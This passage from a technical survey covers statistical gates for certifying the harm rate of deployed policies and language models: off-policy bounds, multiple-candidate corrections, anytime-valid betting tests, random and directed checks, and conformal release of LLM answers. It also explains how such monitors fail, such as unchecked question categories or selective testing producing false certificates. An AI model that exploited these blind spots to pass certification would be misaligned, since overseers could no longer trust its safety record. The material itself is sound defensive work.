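7b ln(2/δ) / (3(t − 1)) + √(2V̂ ln(2/δ) / (t − 1)),

where V̂ is the estimated variance and b is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest action probability. In the example above, b is 20 and the distance shrinks to the two-point margin after about 25,000 rounds. Not knowing the variance therefore more than doubles Bernstein's 11,000.

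Jagerman and colleagues prove that at any single time t, SEA avoids deploying a policy worse than the current one with probability at least 1 − 2δ, or 90% in their experiments. SEA applies the test after every interaction, up to ten million times, so the 90% does not apply to a whole run. SEA also tests the new policy on the same records that trained it, although the bound assumes a policy chosen independently of the test data. Because SEA compares the new policy only with the current one, it offers no protection if the current policy's harm rate is already above τ.

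In simulations with three text-classification datasets and three document-ranking datasets, SEA never deployed a worse policy, but its caution delayed deployment. On a collection of newsgroup posts, it had earned about 1,080 more than the original policy after 10,000 rounds, while a variant that compared the plain estimates, without confidence bounds, had earned about 1,940 more. The variant was just as safe in practice, but these may have been tasks where unlucky samples did little harm. Without bounds, it has no protection against them.

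SEA did worst when clicks contained little information. In one setting, simulated users clicked on the least relevant documents 40% of the time and on the most relevant 60% of the time, and SEA never deployed a new ranking policy, even after ten million rounds. A method that explored without a gate did better on two of the three datasets, raising ranking quality from 0.32 to 0.40 on one and from 0.69 to 0.72 on the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the third, it fell below the original system, so keeping that system was the better choice.

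### Choosing among many candidates

An operator who trains one hundred models will want to deploy the one with the best results. Suppose each model has a harm rate of 6% and the operator tests each on its own 59 questions. Any one model has a 2.6% chance of giving no harmful answers, but the chance that at least one of the hundred gives none is 93%. If one does, it passes the gate even though every model is above the threshold.

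The bound fails because it applies to a candidate fixed in advance, but the operator chose the candidate whose data looked best, partly by chance. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) call this problem hypothesis fishing in *CSPI-MT*. It also affects an operator who tests one candidate at a time but keeps releasing new versions. In *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, Thomas (2017) corrected the error probability for k rounds of improvement from 2δ to kδ. With δ = 5%, this reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. A company that releases a version every five hours, as Cursor can, would complete 20 rounds in just over four days.

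The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. With one hundred candidates and no observed harm, each candidate then needs 149 trials instead of 59. The correction is valid however the operator chooses among the candidates, but it assigns most of the allowed error to candidates that were never likely to be chosen.

Another remedy is to choose the candidate on one part of the data and test it on the rest. Splitting the data may leave too little to identify a good candidate or to confirm it. CSPI-MT uses 20% of the data to pick several promising candidates and tests them together on the other 80%, with bounds that account for the number tested. In two sets of simulations with a 5% error allowance, it passed a candidate more than twice as often as an earlier method that tested only one. A stricter version of the earlier method, valid for any sample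 size, passed none, although at least half of the candidates were improvements. CSPI-MT's guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, found a way to choose and test on the same data. Their method limits how much the choice can depend on any one record. It works as follows:

1. For each candidate, compute confidence bounds on the outcomes that must not get worse, and note how far the worst of these bounds is from its limit.
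2. Add random noise to this distance and to the cut-off. Shortlist the candidates that clear the noisy cut-off, stopping at a fixed number.
3. Recompute the bounds for the shortlist on the full data, without noise but at a stricter error level.
4. Among the candidates that pass, choose the one with the best estimated benefit. If none passes, keep the current policy.

Noise in the second step makes the shortlist *stable*. Replacing one of n records can change the probability of any particular shortlist by at most a factor of exp(g/√n), where the operator chooses g. With g = 0.1 and 12,000 records, that is less than 0.1%. A stable shortlist contains little information about the accidents of this dataset, so testing it on the same data is almost like testing it on new data. The word "almost" has a precise cost. To keep the overall error at δ, the third step must use the error level

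δ′ = (δ − κ) · exp(−g²/2 − g√(ln(2/κ)/2)),

where κ is any number between 0 and δ. For g = 0.1 and δ = 10%, the best choice of κ gives δ′ ≈ 8.1%.

Cho and colleagues applied SNPL to 2,949 candidate policies for deciding who should receive text messages from a large technology company. An acceptable policy could not reduce the number of users who stayed, and could raise costs by at most 50%. SNPL shortlisted at most ten candidates, so each had an error allowance of about 0.8%, compared with about 0.003% under a Bonferroni correction for all 2,949. With 12,000 records and a guarantee valid at any sample size, SNPL found an acceptable policy in 99.3% of simulated repetitions, while the best alternative found one in 34%. SNPL never chose an unacceptable policy in these tests.

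SNPL's advantage over the Bonferroni correction depends on the data. In a synthetic test where the differences between policies were large relative to the noise, SNPL found an improvement only 20% of the time, against 54% for Bonferroni. A low exploration floor also widens SNPL's confidence bounds. It increases the noise that SNPL must add as well, because one record with a large weight can move a bound further.

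### Actions that nobody has tried

All these gates need some data on every action the candidate might take. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) considers a service that has just added items, such as songs, that the current policy has never recommended. Its method, Safe OPG, still produces a bound by treating the reward from an untried action as zero.

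This is safe for a reward that cannot be negative, because the missing reward can only raise the true value. To limit harm, the operator has to put the lower bound on the rate of harmless answers, so that untried actions count as harmful. The earlier limit for a completely unknown model then applies to untried actions, and in the running example that limit is about 4% of answers.

Safe OPG trains the candidate policy on one half of the records and computes the bound on the other, the test half. It caps the importance weights, which reduces noise and can only lower the estimated reward. If the bound is below the required reward, a penalty pulls the candidate back towards the successful choices in the records, and the penalty relaxes once the bound is above that level. The experiments repeat this for 10,000 steps, so the test half influences the policy through the penalty, and the two are not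 fully independent even though the bound requires them to be.

In simulations based on film ratings, Safe OPG always kept at least 95% of the current policy's reward, but it hardly ever chose a new film. Kiyohara and colleagues therefore added a scheme called DEPSUE, which deploys several policies in succession. If the early ones earn more than required, later ones may use the surplus to try new actions. They compared it with a simple mixture that follows the current policy 95% of the time and picks a new action at random otherwise. The task was to choose labels for Wikipedia articles, with 8,000 familiar labels and 2,000 new ones. The table gives the share of new labels chosen:

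| Current policy | Simple mixture | One deployment | Five deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 5.0% | 9.1% | 10.8% |
| Medium | 5.0% | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| Near-optimal | 5.0% | 1.1% | 2.4% |

Conventional methods violated the 95% requirement in all 30 runs with each current policy, while the simple mixture never did. DEPSUE violated it in two runs, both with five deployments and a near-optimal current policy. In that setting, the simple mixture was safer and explored more. DEPSUE helped most when the current policy was poor, because trying new actions then risked less.

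The certificate covers the policy's average reward across all users, not the quality of any new item. Over several deployments, it covers only the average reward since the start, and SaVeR's running balance has the same drawback.

### Certifying a simulator result or a training set

Some operators cannot try a candidate policy on even a small share of real cases. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to decide whether a learned controller may run an industrial plant. The operator first writes a "deployment contract" describing how often to expect conditions such as sensor noise or delays. A controller counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of simulated cases drawn from the contract.

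The method searches the simulator for conditions near the boundary between success and failure, emphasizing those that are likely under the contract. A neural network turns the results into a predicted risk, p. The method adds a correction, c, based on how far the network underestimated the risk of unsafe controllers in a separate set of 500. If p + c is at most 5%, the controller may run. If p alone exceeds 5%, the method rejects the controller. Otherwise, it abstains, and the plant stays with a conventional controller.

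The probability that a candidate is both unsafe and approved is guaranteed to be at most 10%, provided the candidate is like a random draw from the same source as the other 500 controllers. An operator who submits only the best-looking controller breaks this assumption. The correction can also block every candidate. This happens if at least 50 of the 500 controllers are unsafe and have a predicted risk below 95%, because c then exceeds 5%.

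In tests on simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, DEPLOY-RL reached a definite decision in 88.6% of cases, and 4.4% of the controllers it approved were unsafe. The best competing gate reached a decision in 79.8% of cases, and 8.6% of its approved controllers were unsafe. DEPLOY-RL's boundary search took 152 simulator runs, compared with 320 for that competitor. But the certificate applies only to the simulator and the contract, not to the real plant. When actual conditions differed from the contract by 30%, the share of approved controllers that were unsafe rose to 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced it to 9.2%.

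Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, certify the data that trains a policy rather than the policy itself. They start with recordings of simulated robots, some of which exceed a safety budget. A model learns from comparisons of short clips which behaviour looks safer, then scores each recording. A labeller marks 200 randomly chosen recordings as within or over budget. The method tests the 15% of recordings with the highest scores and extends the selection to lower scores as long as the tests succeed. The certificate guarantees with 90% confidence that at most 25% of the selected recordings are unsafe. A new policy then learns by imitating the selected recordings.

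A 25% target is much looser than the 5% threshold in the running example, but there are too few labels to certify 5%. The top 15% contains only about 30 of the 200 labelled recordings, and even if all 30 are safe, the binomial upper bound can be no lower than about 7%. In the experiments, the method certified no tasks at a 5% target and 4 of 15 at 25%. Where it could not certify, it trained on a cautious selection and reported that it had no certificate.

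The resulting policies stayed within budget on average in 12 of the 15 tasks, so the certificate was often stricter than necessary. It can also be too weak. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected recordings were unsafe, yet the policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. Imitating a selection with no unsafe recordings still gave a cost of 37. Small errors in imitation can take a robot into situations that the safe recordings never contained.

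How well the certificate carries over also depends on the learning method. Haroon and Fleming gave the certified recordings to a method that, when trained on the full data, had exceeded the budget on all eight tasks in two families of navigation problems. It stayed within budget in all 36 runs on the four certified tasks. With a looser target of 40% unsafe recordings, it failed on every navigation task for at least one selection. The method is designed to imitate high-reward behaviour, which was often unsafe in these data.

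Like the 59-trial test, the procedure limits the chance of issuing a wrong certificate, but it doesn't limit the share of issued certificates that are wrong. For a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, it issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of repeated draws of the labelled sample, and all of those certificates were wrong. Haroon and Fleming recommend reporting the estimated probability of certification alongside the certificate. Dividing δ by that probability gives an upper limit on the chance that an issued certificate is wrong. For example, if the method certifies half the time, a δ of 10% gives a limit of 20%.

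Haroon and Fleming assessed the policies themselves by running them and counting the runs that went over budget. Pooled across the 15 tasks, the upper bound on the rate of such runs was 22.4%, compared with 62.7% for policies that imitated all the recordings. This bound is a binomial certificate for the policies' behaviour in use, but it averages over tasks and requires running the policies first.

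## Testing the harm rate continuously with a minimum rate of checks

A pre-deployment gate such as the 59-trial test produces one result, at a sample size the operator fixes in advance. Once the assistant is in use, inspectors report new results every day. The operator wants to certify a safe policy as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but an ordinary confidence bound does not allow this.

### Why repeated looks produce a false certificate

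Suppose the assistant's true harm rate is exactly 5%, so a certificate of "below 5%" would be wrong. A 95% upper bound computed once has about a 5% chance of falling below the threshold by luck. Bongers, who studies policy evaluation at the Dutch research institute CWI, explains that if the first bound is inconclusive, collecting more answers and computing it again invalidates the bound, because the sample size then depends on the results.

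The bound always lies a fixed number of standard errors above the estimate, 1.64 for a 95% bound. But by the law of the iterated logarithm, the estimate's error keeps returning to peaks of about √(2 ln ln n) standard errors after n answers, and these peaks grow past any fixed number. An operator who never stops checking will therefore eventually issue a false certificate.

*Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) states the same result for A/B tests. If an experimenter stops at the first significant result, the false-positive rate approaches 100% as the number of observations grows without limit. After 10,000 observations, it can already be more than double the intended rate. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey in which the feature under test had no effect, and tested for an effect after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the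 2,500th. The ordinary test, with a nominal error rate of 5%, found an effect in about 35% of runs, while an anytime-valid test found one in fewer than 5%.

Johari and colleagues argue that looking at results early is a sensible way to save time, so the statistics should allow for it.

### Betting that the policy is safe

The remedy is easiest to understand as a series of bets. The operator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets before each answer that the harm rate is below τ. Write Y = 1 for a harmful answer and Y = 0 for a harmless one. The operator chooses a stake, λ, using only past results. After the inspection, the wealth is multiplied by

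1 + λ(τ − Y).

With τ = 5% and a stake of 0.5, a harmless answer multiplies the wealth by 1.025 and a harmful one by 0.525. Six rounds might go like this:

| Answer | Result | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | 1.025 | 1.025 |
| 2 | Harmless | 1.025 | 1.051 |
| 3 | Harmless | 1.025 | 1.077 |
| 4 | Harmful | 0.525 | 0.565 |
| 5 | Harmless | 1.025 | 0.580 |
| 6 | Harmless | 1.025 | 0.594 |

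At this stake, one harmful answer cancels the gains from about 26 harmless ones. The operator issues a certificate when the wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 5%.

If the true harm rate is h, the expected multiplier is 1 + λ(τ − h). For an unsafe policy, h is at least τ, so the expected multiplier is at most 1 for any stake. The wealth is then a *supermartingale*, a running quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. It is also an *e-process* for the hypothesis that the policy is unsafe, which means that it is never negative and that, if the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the operator stops.

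*Ville's inequality* turns this into a certificate. If the policy is unsafe, then

P(the wealth ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ.

To see why, suppose an operator stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If this happened with probability above 1 in 20, the expected wealth at stopping would exceed 1, which is impossible for a supermartingale that starts at 1. The certificate is anytime-valid because the inequality bounds the probability that the wealth ever reaches the threshold, which covers all the looks at once.

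The stake affects only how quickly the policy can be certified. The largest stake that cannot lead to debt is 1/(1 − τ), or about 1.05. Each harmless answer then multiplies the wealth by 1/0.95, and a single harmful answer reduces it to zero permanently. This is equivalent to the 59-trial test, because 59 harmless answers in a row bring the wealth above 20. With a smaller stake, some wealth remains after a harmful answer, so the test can continue. The stake with the fastest long-run growth is (τ − h)/(τ(1 − τ)), which is 0.84 for a policy with a 1% harm rate and 0.42 for one with a 3% rate. At these stakes, certification takes an average of about 120 inspected answers for the first policy and 610 for the second. The operator doesn't know h, but can estimate it from earlier answers and adjust the stake as the estimate improves. A poor estimate delays the certificate but doesn't make it less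 valid.

### Checking only some of the outputs

Xu and colleagues extend the bet to random checks. Let p be the probability of checking the present output, which is never below the minimum check rate, q, and let L = 1 if the check takes place and 0 if it doesn't. The method replaces Y with the weighted loss

Z = L · Y / p.

Given the output, the expected value of Z is p · Y/p = Y, so the overall average of Z is h. The expected multiplier is therefore still 1 + λ(τ − h), which is at most 1 for an unsafe policy. This argument does not require q to be large.

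The wealth must also never become negative, since Ville's inequality does not hold for a bettor who can go into debt. A harmful output can now count as much as 1/q, so the stake has to satisfy

λ ≤ 1/(1/q − τ) = q/(1 − qτ).

For small q this is almost exactly q. A low check rate therefore slows certification by forcing the operator to make small bets. The table shows the effect for τ = δ = 5%, when the operator checks all outputs at the same rate:

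| Check rate | Largest stake | Outputs needed if checks find no harm | Average outputs needed at a 1% harm rate | Checks among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.05 | 59 | 121 | 121 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 598 | 1,250 | 125 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 5,990 | 12,500 | 125 |

The third column assumes the largest stake, and the last two assume the best stake for a 1% harm rate. The number of checks hardly changes. At a constant rate, a lower q doesn't reduce the number of labels needed for the certificate. It spreads them over more outputs, which exposes more users to the policy before the verdict. A lower q does reduce the labeling needed to keep checking after certification.

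The method fails at q = 0. If the operator obeys the limit on the stake, the stake is zero and the wealth stays at 1. If the operator ignores the limit and never checks some kinds of output, those outputs count as harmless. Suppose a fifth of the questions are about children and nobody checks the answers to them. If 30% of those answers are harmful and 1% of the others are, the true harm rate is 6.8%. The weighted losses average only 0.8%, so the wealth grows and the assistant gets a certificate it should not have. Any positive check rate for the questions about children, however small, would make the certificate valid, though slow to obtain.

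The operator must also know the check probabilities. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) uses the same weighting to audit service records and notes that the method depends on knowing and logging the inspection probabilities. If inspectors skip long answers without reporting it, the recorded probabilities and the weights based on them are wrong.

Xu and colleagues set the cut-off for releasing answers by running a separate wealth process for each possible cut-off. The operator starts from the most cautious cut-off and can relax it step by step, as long as the wealth at every step has reached 1/δ. Each test can use the full δ, which the Bonferroni correction would split among the one hundred candidates. This works because relaxing the cut-off can only add harm. Before the operator could choose any unsafe cut-off, the wealth for the most cautious unsafe one would have to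 reach 1/δ, which happens with probability at most δ. Khosravi and Huo also run one process per cut-off, for a language model that is being updated.

### Directing checks to uncertain cases

If the operator can tell in advance which answers are doubtful, checking those more often can save labels. Xu and colleagues add a predictor, p̂(x), which estimates the probability that the output in situation x is harmful. The loss becomes

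Z = p̂(x) + (L/p) · (Y − p̂(x)).

Z uses the prediction for every output, and the checks correct the prediction's errors. The average of Z is h even if the predictor is bad, so a bad predictor makes the test slower but not invalid. For a fixed label budget, Xu and colleagues derive a rule that makes the probability of a check proportional to the typical size of the predictor's error. The operator has to estimate this size, and they bound how much the estimation errors can reduce the growth in wealth.

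Suppose 90% of questions are routine, with a 1% harm rate, and the other 10% have a 21% harm rate, so the overall rate is 3%. The operator can check at most one answer in ten.

| Way of checking | Check rate, routine | Check rate, risky | Average answers needed | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for all | 10% | 10% | 6,400 | 640 |
| More checks on risky questions | 7.4% | 34% | 4,900 | 490 |
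| Accurate predictor as well | 7.6% | 31% | 4,600 | 460 |

The last method needs 28% fewer labels than the first. But checking riskier cases more often also lowers the minimum check rate, which reduces the maximum stake. If the two harm rates were 0.2% and 8.2%, for an overall rate of 1%, checking in proportion to the square root of the harm rate would take about 10% longer than checking everything equally. With such a wide margin, the operator wants to bet heavily, so the reduced maximum stake outweighs the reduction in noise.

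In simulations and on real data, Xu and colleagues found that directed checks reached equally useful cut-offs with fewer labels than simple strategies did. They present the savings as curves and don't give an overall percentage.

*CELEUS* (2026) similarly uses e-processes to evaluate language models. It selects informative test questions, and a check can be a reference answer, a human judgement or another model's output. The model being evaluated must be fixed before the questions are drawn and must not change afterwards.

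### Records from another, changing policy

An operator can also use the deployed policy's records to bet on a candidate policy before deploying it. If the candidate would always use the new model, each of that model's answers has an importance weight of 1/ε, so the arithmetic is the same as for checks, with ε in place of q.

A difficulty arises when the deployed policy is itself learning. Its probabilities change from day to day, and nobody may know how low they will fall. The operator then cannot calculate a safe stake, since one harmful answer with an unexpectedly large weight could push the wealth below zero. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, avoid this by turning the bet around. They put the weight on good outcomes instead of bad ones. Writing w for the importance weight, the multiplier for an upper bound on harm becomes

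1 + λ(w(1 − Y) − (1 − τ)).

The weighted term is never negative, so a very large weight can only produce a sudden gain, and a stake below 1/(1 − τ) cannot lead to debt whatever the weights are.

However, every answer from the trusted policy has a weight of zero, so it reduces the wealth as a failure would. With ε = 10% and a new model whose harm rate is 1%, certification takes more than 32,000 answers on average, compared with 1,250 when the operator knows the floor and puts the weight on harm. Waudby-Smith and colleagues reduce the noise with a predictor of outcomes, as Xu and colleagues do, and limit the predictor's influence with a number k. A larger k lets the predictor remove more noise but reduces the largest stake to about 1/(1 − τ + k). If the operator predicts that every answer is harmless and sets k to 1/ε, the harmless score becomes 1 − wY. The bet is then the same as in the earlier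 weighted test, with nearly the same limit on the stake. In simulations with predictable outcomes, a larger k gave wider bounds early on and narrower ones later.

The method drops several conditions that earlier bounds needed. The deployed policy may change in response to the data, and the operator doesn't have to fix the sample size or know the largest weight, which need not even exist. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give the example of a trial that assigns a new treatment to one patient in five, but to only one in a thousand in a small high-risk group. Most weights are 5 and a few are 1,000. Bounds based on the largest weight would be very wide, whereas theirs depend on the variation in the observed data. Even at a single fixed sample size, their bounds were narrower in simulations than those Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh published in 2015.

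The remaining conditions are these:

- Each individual weight must be finite. Common support is therefore still necessary, which excludes rules that always pick the action with the highest optimistic estimate.
- The operator must be able to calculate each probability. This can be hard for Thompson sampling, a popular method that chooses actions by drawing at random from its current beliefs.
- Outcomes must lie in a known range, such as 0 to 1.
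- Users' situations may follow one another in any pattern, but earlier actions must not influence them. If bad answers drive cautious users away, the bound no longer describes what would have happened under the candidate.

The basic version also assumes that the candidate's harm rate is constant. Its bounds missed the true value in a simulation where the policy's value changed abruptly after 1,000 rounds. A second version allows the value to change in any way by bounding its average since the start. These bounds are wider, and the average can hide a recent deterioration caused by drift.

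With such bounds, an operator can replace the deployed policy as soon as there is enough evidence for the candidate. The ranking gate SEA also checked after every interaction whether to replace the policy, but its bounds were valid at only one time. Waudby-Smith and colleagues also bound the difference between two policies directly, so the operator doesn't have to split δ between two bounds.

These results concern single decisions. When a policy takes many actions in a row, the weights for each step multiply. If the deployed policy takes the candidate's action half the time at each of ten steps, a sequence that matches the candidate at every step has a weight of 1,024. Bongers calls this problem the curse of horizon and is developing anytime-valid bounds for such tasks. These bounds hold approximately in large samples.

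### A correction that the operator can calculate in advance

The wealth processes of Xu and colleagues define the permitted cut-off only indirectly, so it is hard to say beforehand how cautious the system will be after, for example, 10,000 labels. Hultberg and colleagues provide an explicit formula for an anytime-valid guarantee. After n labelled examples, the operator picks the least cautious setting whose observed harm rate is at most τ − γₙ. For thresholds up to 50%, the correction is

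γₙ = 1.44 √(τ(1 − τ)Hₙ/n), with Hₙ = 2 ln(log₂(n/m) + 1) + ln(π²/(6δ)).

Here m is the smallest sample size at which the correction is at most τ, and so the smallest at which the operator can pick an informative setting. For τ = δ = 5%, m is 138.

The formula comes from dividing time into periods over which the sample size doubles (138 to 275 examples, 276 to 551, and so on). Each stake works best near one sample size, so the proof uses a different stake for each period and gives each period a share of δ. The first period gets 61% of δ, the second 15% and the third 7%. The shares of all the infinitely many periods add up to exactly δ.

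The next table compares the correction with the fixed-sample formula that Hultberg and colleagues use as a benchmark, for τ = δ = 5%:

| Labelled examples | Highest observed harm rate allowed, fixed sample | Highest observed harm rate allowed, anytime-valid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| 100,000 | 4.8% | 4.7% |

Under mild conditions, the true harm rate approaches τ from below at a rate of √(ln ln n / n). A fixed-sample correction shrinks like √(1/n), and the extra factor of √(ln ln n) grows very slowly. Between 10,000 and a million examples, Hₙ rises only from 7.4 to 8.7. Hultberg and colleagues prove that no correction of this form can shrink faster and remain anytime-valid.

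The method needs independent examples from the same population that the system will serve, and harm must not increase as the setting becomes more cautious. A second version allows the examples to come from a different population if the operator knows exactly how much more or less common each kind of case is in deployment. Hultberg and colleagues leave the effect of errors in these ratios as an open problem. Their formula also assumes that the operator labels every example, so an operator who wants to choose which examples to label still needs the method of Xu and colleagues.

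### What continuous validity costs

An operator using the anytime-valid formula needs about 23,000 examples to get the same correction that the fixed-sample formula gives at 10,000. In *A closed-form sample size correction for always-valid inference with optional stopping*, Schultzberg (2026) finds a similar ratio for A/B tests at the music service Spotify. With a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, an experimenter who starts monitoring early must plan for two to three times as many users as a single test needs. For one of the methods, the factor falls to about 1.6 if monitoring starts only at the sample size of the single test. Schultzberg's calculation is a poor guide to testing for rare harms, because the chance of detection falls below the target for outcomes with a frequency of 1% or less.

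This factor applies to the largest sample the operator must plan for, and many tests finish earlier. Suppose an operator expects a harm rate of 3% and sets the betting test's stake for that rate. The fixed test takes 650 trials and passes a 3% policy 82% of the time, while the betting test would certify the same policy within 650 trials only about two-thirds of the time. But if the policy's harm rate is 1%, the betting test finishes after about 190 trials on average, while the fixed test still takes all 650. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes the same trade-off. At 2,676 observations, a fixed test detected the effect 95% of the time and the sequential test 73%, but the sequential test needed fewer observations on average when it could stop as soon as it had a result.

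Not knowing the right stake further reduces a betting test's power to detect an effect. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) compares three tests of the same effect on 100 observations. The fixed test detects it 91% of the time. A betting test that is given the size of the effect detects it 79% of the time, and one that estimates the size as data arrive detects it only 47% of the time.

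Koning and van Meer show that an operator who fixes the maximum number of observations in advance can avoid this loss. The operator plans an ordinary test and tracks the probability that it will pass, given the results so far and assuming that the harm rate is exactly τ. For the 59-trial test, this probability starts at 4.8%, rises to 23% after 30 harmless answers and reaches 100% after 59. This sequence of probabilities is anytime-valid, and at the end it gives the same result as the ordinary test.

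The operator can use a value of 23% as the allowed error of a new test, although it is not yet a certificate. After 30 harmless answers, an operator who finds the original plan too strict could switch to a test of 56 further answers that allows one harmful answer. The overall error would still be at most 5%.

The operator can also stop before the probability reaches 100%. Stopping at 90% raises the error rate by a factor of at most 1/0.9, so a final test with a 4.5% error rate keeps the overall rate to at most 5%. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) builds a general procedure on this idea and reports near-optimal power, with large savings in data when the effect is real.

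These constructions suit a trial with a known end. An assistant that stays in use indefinitely has no final test to match, so its operator must accept the wider bounds or plan a series of separate trials and divide δ among them.

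## Certifying the answers of a language model that is still being trained

The hospital assistant that Khosravi and Huo describe changes while the operator is testing it. It runs on a small language model inside the hospital, which trains the model on local cases and installs an update every week. The hospital uses reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and the model receives a reward if the answer passes. The hospital's program, called the *verifier*, flags wrong dosages, unsuitable treatments and faulty guideline citations. The contract limits the flagged share of released answers to 5%.

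Khosravi and Huo's method, Conformal Selective Acting, decides which answers to release and does not change the training. It makes each decision before it has the verifier's result. If the result came first, the hospital could withhold every flagged answer and would need no certificate. The method is therefore useful only where results arrive late or waiting for them is impractical. In the paper's experiments, for example, the verifier compares each answer with a known correct one, which no hospital has when a patient asks a question.

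### Harm among released answers

Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 questions, releases 400 answers and withholds the rest, and 40 of the released answers are harmful. The harm rate is 4% of all questions but 10% of released answers. The contract limits the rate among released answers, which is also the risk to a patient who receives an answer. The method of Xu and colleagues controls the rate among all questions, because it counts a withheld answer as harmless. When Khosravi and Huo applied that method to questions from a medical exam, the harm rate was 12.8% of all questions and 20.6% of released answers. In a simulation with a 10% threshold, the rates were 4.2% and 14.7%.

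The rate among released answers is harder to certify because, as *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) explains, it is a ratio whose denominator is also random. Khosravi and Huo avoid the ratio. Write A = 1 if the assistant releases the answer and A = 0 if it doesn't, and Y = 1 if the answer is harmful. The harm rate among released answers is at most τ exactly when the average of

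A · (Y − τ)

is zero or less. A withheld answer contributes nothing, a harmless release contributes −τ and a harmful release contributes 1 − τ. In the example, the total is 40 × 0.95 − 360 × 0.05 = 20, so the assistant is over the limit by 20 harmful answers.

A stricter cut-off does not always reduce the share of released answers that are harmful. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) uses a similar formula and notes that its value can rise or fall as the cut-off changes. If an assistant releases 100 answers, five of them harmful, and a stricter cut-off removes 20 harmless ones, the harm rate rises from 5% to 6.25%.

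Withholding everything always satisfies the limit, so the share of answers released matters as well. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), research on this trade-off goes back to Chow's work in 1970 on classifiers that may decline to answer, and methods usually maximise or report the share released without guaranteeing a minimum. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the least that any method must withhold. If the harm rate would be h with every answer released, the withheld share is at least

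(h − τ) / (1 − τ).

A model with an 8% harm rate must withhold at least 3.2% of its answers to meet a 5% threshold, and one with a 31.5% harm rate must withhold at least 28%. Reaching these minimums requires a score that ranks harmful answers last. In Kotte's tests on six language models, the best general-purpose score rated a wrong answer less reliable than a right one 60% to 82% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing.

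### One test for each cut-off

That score is self-consistency, which Khosravi and Huo also use. The model answers each question five times, the assistant takes the majority answer, and the score is the share of answers that disagree with it. A low score means the model is confident. The method then adjusts the score using labelled examples and sets 15 cut-offs. At a given cut-off, the assistant would release every answer that scores at or below it.

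Each cut-off has its own betting test, of the kind described in the previous section. An answer changes the wealth of only those cut-offs that would have released it. The table follows three cut-offs at a 5% threshold, with a stake of 0.5 for each:

| Answer | Score | Result | Wealth, cut-off 0.1 | Wealth, cut-off 0.3 | Wealth, cut-off 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Harmless | 1.025 | 1.025 | 1.025 |
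| 2 | 0.2 | Harmless | 1.025 | 1.051 | 1.051 |
| 3 | 0.4 | Harmful | 1.025 | 1.051 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 0.2 | Harmless | 1.025 | 1.077 | 0.565 |

The harmful answer counts against only the loosest cut-off, since the other two would have withheld it.

The method certifies a cut-off when its wealth is high enough, and the assistant uses the loosest certified cut-off for the next answer. If no cut-off is certified, the assistant withholds everything. With 15 cut-offs, the basic version allows each a false-certificate probability of δ/30, so for δ = 5% the wealth must reach 600 instead of 20. Kotte avoids this division by relaxing the cut-off step by step, as Xu and colleagues do. But a strict cut-off releases few answers and may take a long time to pass, which would delay the looser ones in Kotte's scheme.

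Khosravi and Huo set the stake for each cut-off to its average margin so far divided by (1 − τ)², up to a cap. This is very cautious at low thresholds. At τ = 5%, the stake that gives the fastest growth is 19 times as large.

### Why withheld answers need checking

The method verifies every answer, including those the assistant withholds. If it verified only released answers, an assistant with no certified cut-off would release nothing, so the verifier would have nothing to check and no cut-off could ever pass. An assistant with a cut-off already certified from earlier data could keep using it, but could never move to a looser one, because the evidence for that lies in the answers it withholds. Provided that the harm is visible in the answer itself, checking withheld answers replaces the exploration floor here at no risk to patients.

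Kotte tested the value of results for withheld answers by calibrating release rules on one dataset and using them on another. With a 10% target, a fixed rule exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. So did a rule that adjusted itself using only the results for released answers, whatever its step size. A monitor that also used the results for withheld answers never exceeded the target in the same 16 cases. On easier data, the monitor released 65% to 97% of answers.

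Kotte also offers a proof that results from released answers alone cannot support an anytime guarantee if the data can change arbitrarily. In the proof, an adversary makes the first released answer harmful, which puts the observed rate over the limit. But the adversary could do the same to an operator who verifies every answer, because that operator also decides whether to release an answer before seeing the result. The case for checking withheld answers therefore depends on the stalled cut-off and on Kotte's experiments.

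Checking everything is expensive if the verifier is a person or another language model. Khosravi and Huo therefore allow random checks and weight each result by the inverse of its check probability, as Xu and colleagues do. If that probability never falls below q, their upper bound on the time to certification grows by a factor of at most 1/q. They tested this on mathematics problems with a 40% threshold, running each check rate 20 times:

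| Check rate q | Answers before first certificate | Checks among them | Share released | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 70 | 93% | 1 of 20 |
| 50% | 138 | 69 | 86% | 3 of 20 |
| 20% | 312 | 62 | 71% | 6 of 20 |
| 10% | 705 | 71 | 47% | 6 of 20 |

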